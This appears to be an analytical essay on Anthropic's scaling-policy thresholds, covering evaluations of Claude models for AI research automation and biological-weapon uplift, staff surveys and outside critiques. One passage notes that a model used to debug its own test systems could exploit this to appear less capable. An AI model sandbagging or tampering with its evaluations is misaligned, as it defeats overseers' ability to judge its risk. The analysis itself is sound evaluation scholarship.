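Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a threshold for a similar set of abilities, called autonomous replication and adaptation, which is roughly a model's ability to keep copies of itself running without human help. A model that reached the threshold would have needed stronger safeguards. The 2024 version turned this threshold into the checkpoint. Anthropic explained in its changelog that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities,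 at the levels first considered, required ASL-3 protection.

In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. AI R&D-4 was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic now used the checkpoint to rule out both.

| Level | Ability | What Anthropic required |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A wide range of software tasks of two to eight hours | Further testing; ASL-3 security as a goal |
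| AI R&D-4 | Full automation of an entry-level, remote-only researcher's work | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatic acceleration of effective scaling | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states, and probably a similar written case |

The numbering is confusing because AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, while Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models calls the same level "ASL-4 autonomy". In May 2025, Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because of biological risk. Critics objected that a later model under the same protections that could replace the company's junior researchers would need no further security, only the written case. They thought ASL-3 was a reasonable precaution at the checkpoint but too weak for an unlimited supply of automated researchers. They also wanted the company to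 practise applying its safeguards before the stakes became so high.

Anthropic's reason for the change is sound but incomplete. A model that can do a day's programming is a useful product, and the theft of its weights would probably not be a catastrophe. But the critics' proposal also had the advantage that Anthropic had tests for the checkpoint. Moving the trigger up to AI R&D-4 made Anthropic's safeguards depend on an ability that is much harder to measure.

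### The Claude 4 results

Anthropic measured the checkpoint with *rule-out evaluations*, tests chosen because a model that cannot solve them should be unable to reach the threshold. It used two for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. The first was the hardest part of SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real bug reports from Python projects. Anthropic took the 42 problems it expected to take an engineer more than an hour, and set the cutoff at solving more than half of them, averaged over ten runs. The second was a single task designed by METR, in which the model writes an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. A model exceeded the cutoff if more than 20% of its attempts reached a set level of accuracy.

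Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored below the threshold for the bug reports but above the one for the METR task. Opus 4 solved 16.6 of the 42 bug reports on average, and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4. On the METR task, 15 of Opus 4's 46 attempts succeeded (33%), as did 8 of Sonnet 4's 29 (28%). Anthropic called the METR task saturated and "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation".

Anthropic's section on autonomy gives the two results but doesn't say whether the models had reached the checkpoint. They probably had not, because models that solve about 40% of one set of problems do not seem to have mastered a wide range of such tasks. That conclusion rests on one remaining test, though, which covers only one kind of work. If the checkpoint had been a trigger, Anthropic would have had to decide whether Sonnet 4, which it released under the lower ASL-2 standard, had reached it.

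Anthropic did not rely on the checkpoint. It also ran harder tests aimed at AI R&D-4. One suite asked the model to improve machine-learning code, and Opus 4 was mostly below the lines that Anthropic had set:

- It made a piece of low-level code run 73 times faster in its best attempt, against a line of 100 for the hardest version of the task.
- It sped up the training of a small language model by a factor of 3 on average, against 4 for an expert's solution.
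- Its compiler for an unfamiliar programming language handled 64% of the basic test cases and 9% of the advanced ones, against a line of 90%.
- It trained a simulated four-legged robot well enough to cross the line in one run, but most runs fell well short.

A second suite consisted of scaled-down research projects like those Anthropic's own staff do. Anthropic was confident that a score below 0.6 ruled out AI R&D-4. Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, but the older and generally weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.440. Anthropic was still investigating why the newer models scored lower, and suggested that it had tuned the prompts and settings mainly for the older model. If so, poor elicitation lowered Opus 4's score, and the model was closer to the 0.6 threshold than that score indicated.

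Anthropic knew of this weakness. In October 2024 it admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It also said that in one domain it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead of designing its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer mentioned in its first policy. The new policy dropped the figure because Anthropic did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. The checkpoint's margin was therefore wide in hours of work, but nobody had measured how much more training or how much better tools a model would need to cross it.

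### When the harder tests ran out

Six months later, the harder tests could no longer rule out AI R&D-4 either. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had "roughly reached" the thresholds it had set for ruling out that level with automated tests. The model scored 0.604 on the second suite, just over the threshold of 0.6, and crossed the thresholds on most tasks in the first. It sped up language-model training 16.5-fold, and Anthropic had estimated that a 4-fold speedup represented four to eight hours of human work. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of research ability, and announced that it would discontinue the first suite.

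| Measure | Line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint: hard bug reports solved, on average | More than 50% | 16.6 of 42 (40%) | 21 of 45 (47%) | 21.24 of 45 (47%) |
| AI R&D-4: best speed-up of low-level code | 100× | 73× | 252× | 427× (190× with the standard scaffold) |
| Staff who thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, by Anthropic's count | Under half; none set for Opus 4.6 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 |

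In the first two rows, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 stayed below the threshold on the easier test but crossed it on most of the harder ones, the reverse of the expected order. If Anthropic had relied on the bug reports alone, it would have concluded that both models lacked the checkpoint ability, and its 2025 policy would have let it exclude AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 without further testing. By then, its own harder tests could no longer exclude AI R&D-4.

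Scoring explains part of the difference. The bug-report score is an average over repeated runs, while on most of the other tests Anthropic reported the best of 30 attempts, so a single good attempt could put a model over the threshold. Scoring can't be the full explanation, because both models' average scores on the low-level code also exceeded the threshold. The work differs too. In the code-improvement tasks, the model can measure its progress and keep trying, whereas a bug report requires it to work out what somebody else's program should do. The bug-report score also barely changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 while the speed-up record rose sharply, so the bug-report test may have stopped measuring the abilities that were improving.

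None of this proves that a model can have the research ability without the software ability. Anthropic had set the lines on the harder tests cautiously, so a model could cross them while still far from replacing a researcher. The checkpoint relied on the tests being ordered in the same way as the abilities, and they were not. A developer can be right that one ability requires another and still draw the wrong conclusion from a test of the easier one.

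The results were even harder to interpret because they depended heavily on the scaffold, the software around the model. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 achieved a best speed-up of 190, worse than its predecessor's 252. An experimental scaffold raised it to 427. By Anthropic's estimates, a speed-up of 200 represents about 8 hours of human work and one of 300 about 40 hours, so changing the scaffold moved the result from under a working day to more than a working week. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools might be limiting the model more than its own abilities were. It also disclosed that, under time pressure, its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the systems that tested it. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for this model, but a model with harmful aims could exploit the same arrangement to make itself look less capable.

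### Asking the staff

After exhausting its automated tests, Anthropic relied mainly on its employees' opinions. It had begun asking them in May 2025, when four technical staff spent over two hours trying Opus 4 on their own research tasks. None of them thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's job. Anthropic's criteria were that fewer than half should think so and that the median estimate of the productivity boost should be below threefold. Four people are too few to establish even that fewer than half of all the researchers would think the model capable. If half did, four chosen at random would still all say no about 6% of the time.

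For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 people, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Their median estimate of the productivity gain was 100%. Two called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with serious caveats, but none thought it had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Most would rather have given up the new model than Claude Code, which suggests that much of the gain came from the tool.

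In its survey on Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead asked whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. This was a better question because it allowed for improvements after release. Anthropic also widened the sample to include people who used the model less intensively, and set no cutoff for the results in advance. Of the 16 respondents, 11 thought replacement unlikely, 3 thought it likely and 2 thought it already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that all five had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the result as 0 of 16.

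The most detailed criticism of this evidence is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so an accurate count would be 15 who thought replacement unlikely and one without an answer. The most reassuring option on the form was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would also have chosen it. Respondents read on the form that the survey was a main input to ruling the threshold in or out, and the questions were about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because it had found in earlier trials with software developers how hard that is.

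METR treated the selective follow-up as a minor issue and found no sign of strong pressure on the five respondents. The follow-up matters more if people make mistakes in both directions. Anthropic questioned only the alarming answers, so it could correct respondents who had overrated the model but not those who had underrated it. The follow-up could therefore only move the count towards a pass.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Its reasons included its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it decided to release Opus 4.6.

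In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic going ahead based on a staff survey once the tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, although he thought the release was right and other companies' systems were worse. He argued that if a model does well on every test for a property, the developer should either presume that the model has it or admit that it needed better tests. Anthropic effectively chose the second, with some justification, because AI R&D-4 concerns a whole job and the suites tested only pieces of it. The survey measured the right ability, though crudely. Staff complained that Opus 4.6 lacked taste in finding simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large bodies of code, faults that short tasks are poor at revealing.

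### The February 2026 statement

Anthropic called its case for the exclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought it highly probable that models in the near future could cross the threshold. On February 10, 2026, it said that exclusion was becoming harder. Because it did not want to rely on subjective judgement alone, it released with that statement a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, which described the danger that the model might pursue harmful aims of its own and the safeguards against that danger. In November it had promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

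AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case about misaligned goals, which the sabotage report was meant to supply. If the report was good enough, Anthropic met the requirements whether or not the model had crossed the threshold, and a mistaken pass would do much less harm. Anthropic had written in November that it no longer expected its AI R&D-4 tests to be "load-bearing". The company was now applying the safeguards before it believed the threshold required them, which also answers part of the earlier criticism.

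The same solution does not extend to AI R&D-5, which called for at least ASL-4 security. The company still needed to show that the model lacked that ability, and the natural argument was another upward inference, from "cannot replace a junior researcher" to "cannot dramatically accelerate AI progress". METR's discussion of the later Risk Report gives a counterexample, in which AI systems might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction of research. Progress could then speed up enormously even though no model had fully automated the work. In that case, AI R&D-5 does not require AI R&D-4, so the two thresholds themselves are not nested.

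### A threshold based on the pace of progress

Two weeks after the statement, on February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole scheme with version 3.0 of the policy. The new threshold for automated research was whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers found this ambiguous, so Anthropic specified in version 3.1, published in April, that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

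The median respondent in the Opus 4.6 survey estimated a productivity gain of 100%, or a doubling, so on the second reading Anthropic's staff would already have put the company at the threshold. Overall progress can rise by much less than productivity because it also depends on computing power for experiments, which faster researchers do not increase.

Version 3.0 also changed what happens when a model crosses the threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic then commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims that the company describes as "no hard commitments". It also promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Wrongly concluding that a model is below the threshold therefore leads to less serious breaches of Anthropic's commitments than it did under AI R&D-5, but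 the model is just as dangerous.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other important fields, and concluded that the risk from automated research in any field was very low. Anthropic used AI research as it had used the old checkpoint, as an easier ability whose absence suggests that a model also lacks the harder ones. METR thought that AI research probably would be automated first, but wanted an explicit argument for this, ideally with evidence comparing how close models are to automating different sciences. Without that argument, a model's inability to automate AI research is weak evidence about what a model specialised for biology or chemistry could do.

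## Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and the two levels of biological risk

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sonnet 4 passed the lower-level test for dangerous biological ability, so Anthropic released it under ordinary safeguards. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 lacked the lower-level ability, so it added stricter safeguards as a precaution and needed separate evidence that the model had not reached the next level.

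### The thresholds as they stood

Anthropic named the levels ASL-3 and ASL-4 (AI Safety Level) after the sets of safeguards they would trigger. A model reached the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background. At the time, this threshold covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. The higher threshold required a model to be able to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or dramatically lowering the technical barriers.

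The two levels differed in how hard the work was and in who received the help, a science student in one case and a state's scientists in the other.

Anthropic added the higher threshold to its policy on March 31, 2025, less than two months before the release, and still described its work on that level as preliminary. Its own tests covered only biology. For chemical weapons, it drew on analysis by British and American government institutes, and for nuclear and radiological weapons, it drew on tests by the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Anthropic does not publish the results of those nuclear and radiological tests.

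### Results at the lower level

The most important test was an uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4 and 2.53-fold for Opus 4.

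Anthropic had decided that uplift of up to 2.8-fold kept the risk acceptable and that 5-fold or more would add significant risk. Because the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have produced only a 4-fold uplift, so the trial could produce a pass or an unclear result but could not show that a model was dangerous.

Opus 4's result was barely within the acceptable range. If the control group had averaged three points lower, at 22%, the uplift would have been 2.86-fold, which is over the limit. A three-point difference could easily be chance in a group of ten. Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the lower-level ability. Sonnet 4 had a much wider margin, since its group would have needed to average 70% to reach the limit. However, that group used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which was probably less capable than the released one.

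| Test of the lower-level ability | Marks | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
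| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| LAB-Bench, four question sets | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close to human level |

Anthropic's thresholds do not fully explain its decisions. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range in the uplift trial, but Anthropic still declined to clear it. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle range on both virology tasks. Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation of models in that range, but Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4, noting that it was below the threshold for ruling the ability in. The image questions could no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, because an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already outscored the experts on them.

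The opinions of specialists gave Anthropic good reason to treat the two models differently. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the models. They noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of the process, but only modest improvement in Sonnet 4. However, Anthropic weighed all the evidence together, and someone who had only the published scores could not have predicted its decisions.

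### How Anthropic excluded the higher level

Anthropic gave both Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 the three higher-level tests. It did not rely on Sonnet 4's pass at the lower level to clear that model at the higher one.

| Test | Mark for a pass | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Creative biology": unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms | None fixed; a score similar to Sonnet 3.7's 0.41 counts as weak evidence | Opus 4: 0.45; Sonnet 4: 0.37 | An easier stand-in |
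| Six short tasks in computational biology | A score below a lower bound set with outside partners | Both models clearly below on four tasks; many outputs above on the other two | An easier stand-in, covering parts of the work |
| Two days of conversation between the model and a biosecurity expert about weapon ideas and design | None fixed; the expert's written judgement | Opus 4 gave some help in at least one place, but no more than Sonnet 3.7 | The higher-level ability, as judged by one person |

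Only the expert's sessions addressed the higher-level ability directly. Both the expert's judgement and the creative biology test relied partly on comparing Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7, so much of the case for Opus 4 depended on the earlier conclusion that Sonnet 3.7 was far from the threshold. Anthropic did not treat the creative biology score as strong evidence because it recognised that, when each model is compared only with the one before, small gains can add up until a model crosses the threshold unnoticed.

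Anthropic's choice of score also suits the lower level better than the higher one. It reported the average over repeated answers because an attacker could not tell which answers were correct. That is a fair assumption about a student, but a state programme has scientists and laboratories that can check answers. If Anthropic had taken the best of 30 answers to each question, Opus 4 would have scored 0.81 and Sonnet 4 0.74. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, expected human experts to score about 10%, so even the averages were far above that.

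The higher-level tests also barely separated the two models. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 differed enough at the lower level to need different safeguards, but their margins of error on creative biology overlapped, and both were clearly below the bar on the same four computational tasks. The results would look like this if both models were far from the higher threshold, but also if the tests were insensitive.

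The exclusion was still probably correct. A model that might or might not help a student is unlikely to transform a state weapons programme, so Opus 4's borderline result at the lower level is some evidence against danger at the higher one. But this argument assumes that any model dangerous at the higher level would also be dangerous at the lower one, and the three higher-level tests were too weak to justify the exclusion without that assumption.

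### Whether ASL-4 had been defined

On the day of the release, the newsletter Obsolete accused Anthropic of dropping a promise. Its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts that Anthropic had committed in September 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic was now treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model and said it had ruled out the need for the ASL-4 Standard, but according to Obsolete, its current policy did not publicly define ASL-4.

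An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Since October 2024, the ASL labels had referred to increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and Anthropic no longer had to define future sets in advance. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete responded that the original promise was more specific because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy lacked for ASL-4.

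Part of the dispute comes from using "ASL-4" for both a capability threshold and the ASL-4 Standard, the safeguards that a model at that level would need. Anthropic had published the threshold in March but had not fully worked out the safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic was still prioritizing preparations for ASL-4 in this area, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.5*.

Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 was meaningful because a developer can show, before designing certain safeguards, that a model does not need them, if it knows which ability would make them necessary. But Anthropic's reply does not answer the complaint about the broken promise, because defining the next level early makes a developer less likely to find that a model has reached that level before safeguards are ready. Obsolete's point about the missing tests is stronger, because two of Anthropic's three higher-level tests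 had no fixed pass mark. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of its policy, but the main version history on its website did not mention it.

### From Opus 4.1 to CB-1 and CB-2

Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. Its policy required a new round of tests only if effective compute had grown at least fourfold or six months of improvements had accumulated since the last full assessment, and Opus 4.1 met neither condition. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports a voluntary set of automated tests, chosen mainly to confirm that the model remained below ASL-4. Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 on creative biology, against 0.47 for Opus 4. It improved slightly on two of the six computational tasks and stayed below the lower bound on four. Anthropic held no new sessions with experts, so it did not repeat its only direct test of the higher-level ability.

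In November 2025, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.5 had not crossed the higher threshold, by then called CBRN-4. Mowshowitz called the decision non-trivial. The threshold's definition now included raising a second-tier state bioweapons programme to the sophistication and success of a first-tier one. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) objected that a model could significantly help a state with advanced weapons and still fall below the threshold if the programme did not reach the first tier.

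By February 2026, Anthropic had begun to use separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). The lower threshold, CB-1, kept nearly its 2025 wording, but Anthropic rewrote the higher one, CB-2, in May 2026.

| Version | Who receives the help | What the model must do | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons | Not specified in the Claude 4 system card |
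| April 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts | Significantly help them to make or obtain weapons and use them | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic called the change a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days after the change took effect. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, said it weakened the policy, because the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and counts only help that replaces a top specialist. He pointed out that the policy itself describes the change as a revision.

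He is right about the kind of help, but "strictly harder" is too strong. The old wording required a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19, while the new wording requires only one of comparable size. A model that could replace a specialist in creating a weapon capable of roughly that much harm might cross the new threshold but not the old one.

Anthropic's defence was that its arguments for earlier models would also show them to be below the new threshold. This defence covers models that were below the old threshold, but the critics worry about a model that would have crossed the old threshold and is now below the new one. Anthropic published its assessment of a possible example two weeks later.

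Before that, Anthropic cleared Opus 4.8 using only automated tests, because it judged the model no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which had already been through the full set, including trials with people. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions whether the older clearance could carry over, because that would require Opus 4.8 to be no better than Mythos Preview in any relevant respect, and because the threshold had since changed. Opus 4.8 did better on two tests. One asked models to predict how RNA sequences would perform, and Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 against Mythos Preview's 0.768. Anthropic responded by adding a measure limited to the best sequences, on which Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214. The new measure makes sense, because a designer would only pursue the best candidates, but Anthropic chose it after Opus 4.8 had scored higher on the original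 one.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the models after it

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. That sounds like significant help to an expert-backed team, so Mythos 5 might have crossed the April threshold if the weapons were destructive enough. The May wording also required the model to be able to replace the rarest experts, which Anthropic believed it could not do in most cases, although it might in a few areas.

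The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in crop protection. Three plant pathologists and three general microbiologists, all with doctorates, were each paired with a specialist in using language models and given 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered plant disease. Two of the microbiologists' teams beat all three plant pathologists' teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

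If specialist knowledge made no difference and the teams finished in random order, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The result is therefore consistent with Anthropic's suggestion that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But all six teams used the model, so the exercise does not show whether the specialists would have won without it.

The model also did well on the automated CB-2 tests. On the RNA task, its average design and prediction scores were both higher than those of three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had attempted it. In a test of predicting which modified virus shells would assemble, it had the highest median score of any Claude model. Anthropic describes these abilities as "necessary but insufficient" for designing new biological sequences, so a high score proves little. A low score would be reassuring, but the virus-shell test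 could no longer provide that reassurance because every model since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had exceeded its threshold.

Anthropic therefore based its clearance of Mythos 5 on the weaknesses that people had noticed. The model recombined published ideas but rarely produced new ones. It carried out plans despite spotting flaws in them, and it recovered poorly when testers pointed out its mistakes. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. These failings are relevant, but Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it did not know whether they would work.

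Anthropic added safeguards despite the clearance. In Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, new filters send requests about advanced biology to an older model. Vetted users can apply for access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. These measures protect less against theft. The company kept its ASL-3 security and admitted that a determined and sophisticated state would have a significant chance of obtaining the model without its safeguards, although it did not think states were making this a priority. CB-2 concerns well-resourced attackers, so a mistaken clearance would matter most if one of them stole the model, which is where Anthropic's protection is weakest.

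Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for the leading models that followed. It treated Claude Opus 5, released in July, as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2, and in September it judged Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 to be below the CB-2 threshold. The automated tests changed less than the models did. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* dates the RNA design task, the newest automated CB-2 test known to MCNAIR, to the Opus 4.8 card in May. The test is older than that, since Anthropic says in the card that it had already reported results from it.

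### Does designing a new weapon require the lower-level skills?

No Claude model has yet put nesting to the test here, because Anthropic has not found one that has the CB-2 ability.

The wording of CB-2 allows an exception, in which a model crosses that threshold by contributing only rare design skill but still does badly on the CB-1 tests. CB-2 requires that a team be able to complete the whole process with the model's help, from designing an agent to spreading it, but the model only has to supply the expertise the team lacks. A team with recent PhDs can presumably follow a laboratory protocol already, and protocols are a large part of what the CB-1 tests measure.

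Mythos 5 showed a mild form of this pattern. Anthropic found it considerably more capable in chemistry and biology overall than Mythos Preview, but it scored lower on both long virology tasks, with 0.77 against 0.81 on the first and 0.91 against 0.94 on the second. Its score on the first task was also below the 0.83 Opus 4 scored 13 months earlier, although Anthropic may not have calculated the two scores in the same way. Anthropic did not think the model had become less able, and explained that its answers were shorter and often skipped small steps that the graders reward. An expert can fill in those steps, and a beginner, who might not notice the gaps, could still ask the model to explain further. The example therefore shows a weakness in the test more than a real exception to nesting.

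Chemists who tested Mythos 5 also found that more knowledgeable users got more out of it. A trial with novices could therefore miss help that is available to experts, and the size of a novice's gain is a poor guide to the size of an expert's. Nesting could still hold, since a model that is very useful to experts may also be useful enough to beginners to reach CB-1.

Even the tests aimed at CB-2 rank models in different orders. In Anthropic's tests on the RNA task, Opus 4.8 scored higher than any earlier Claude model at predicting how the full set of sequences would perform, but it did worse than the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 at designing sequences. If two parts of the same task give different rankings, a test of basic laboratory knowledge is unlikely to track design ability closely.

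For general-purpose models, nesting is still the more likely assumption. The order of events fits it, since Anthropic was already applying CB-1 protections to its leading models a year before one came close to CB-2. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from one company's models and because Anthropic now treats new leading models as having CB-1 abilities by default, without first showing that they do.

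This default has made the lower-level tests less reliable. In one of them, models design DNA fragments that must both work and get past suppliers' screening. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes the grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. It has focused on improving its CB-2 tests and left this one largely unchanged, and in June Mythos 5 succeeded for two of the ten. A developer that treated Mythos Preview's zero as a pass, and inferred that the model would also pass at the higher level, would have cleared its most capable model at the time because of a grading error.

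## Biology question tests and laboratory trials

Written biology questions and laboratory trials both assess the risk that a model could help an untrained person produce a known pathogen, but the trials are much closer to the real activity. A low score on the questions may clear a model, but a high score does not show that it is dangerous, because answering questions about an experiment is easier than helping a beginner complete one.

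### Scores against human experts

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, consists of questions about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and no others, so guessing would succeed on at most about 1 question in 16. Expert virologists averaged 22%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them on questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026). By 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

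In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave this and other question sets to ten people from fields such as English and philosophy. The participants sometimes had help from AI models and sometimes had only the internet. On the virology test, they scored 28% with models and 5% without.

| Question set | Experts | Novices with models | Models alone |
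|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% | 28% | 55–61% (latest models in 2026) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 41% | 41% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 25% | 49% (best) |

On two of the three sets, the novices did much worse than the models they could consult, although the 2026 virology scores come from newer models than the ones the novices had.

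Models do not outscore experts on every question set. ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench collection, tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on it in 2026, below the expert baseline of 54%. The version in *LABBench2* (2026) draws partly on unpublished protocols. An expert introduces an error, such as a changed incubation temperature, and asks what went wrong. A developer that used ProtocolQA alone could have cleared GPT-5.3 Codex even though other leading models scored far above experts on the virology test. The below-expert score would justify clearance only if producing a pathogen requires the skill that ProtocolQA measures.

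### Why a saturated question set clears nobody

Until 2025, developers could argue that a model that knew less than an expert could not replace one. Once every new model outscores the experts, a developer can no longer get the low score that this argument needs. Nor does a high score tell it much about which models are dangerous:

odds of danger after the test = odds before × P(solves | dangerous) / P(solves | harmless)

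If dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to solve the test, the fraction is 1 and the developer has learned nothing.

Some developers acknowledge that these tests have limits. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the virology test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Beam's developer also left out the questions with images, using only 107 of the 279. A developer that discounts a high score because the test measures only knowledge has to explain why a low score would be reassuring. The usual explanation is that the knowledge is necessary for misuse but not sufficient, which is the nesting assumption again.

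In 2025, a critic complained that AI companies' safety reports included expert-level scores without explaining why the companies had ruled out danger. OpenAI had concluded that o3 was close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but could not yet do so. Yet o3 matched or beat the experts on three of its four biology tests, and OpenAI described the fourth as nearing saturation. The critic thought these results, if anything, suggested danger. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores or saying what result would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic gave thresholds for Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its decision depended on.

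The critic also suspected poor elicitation. On one set of cyberattack tasks, other researchers had raised the performance of Meta's model from 5% to 100%. That model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown this.

The developers' best reply would have been that answering questions well is not the same as helping a beginner with laboratory work. This was reasonable, but there was little evidence for it in mid-2025. Published laboratory studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. The first large trial began that June and used some of the models the critic had written about.

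### The randomized trial of 2025

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a trial run by the non-profit Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

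Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training and a statement of each goal, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease. The main outcome was completing all three. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

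| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
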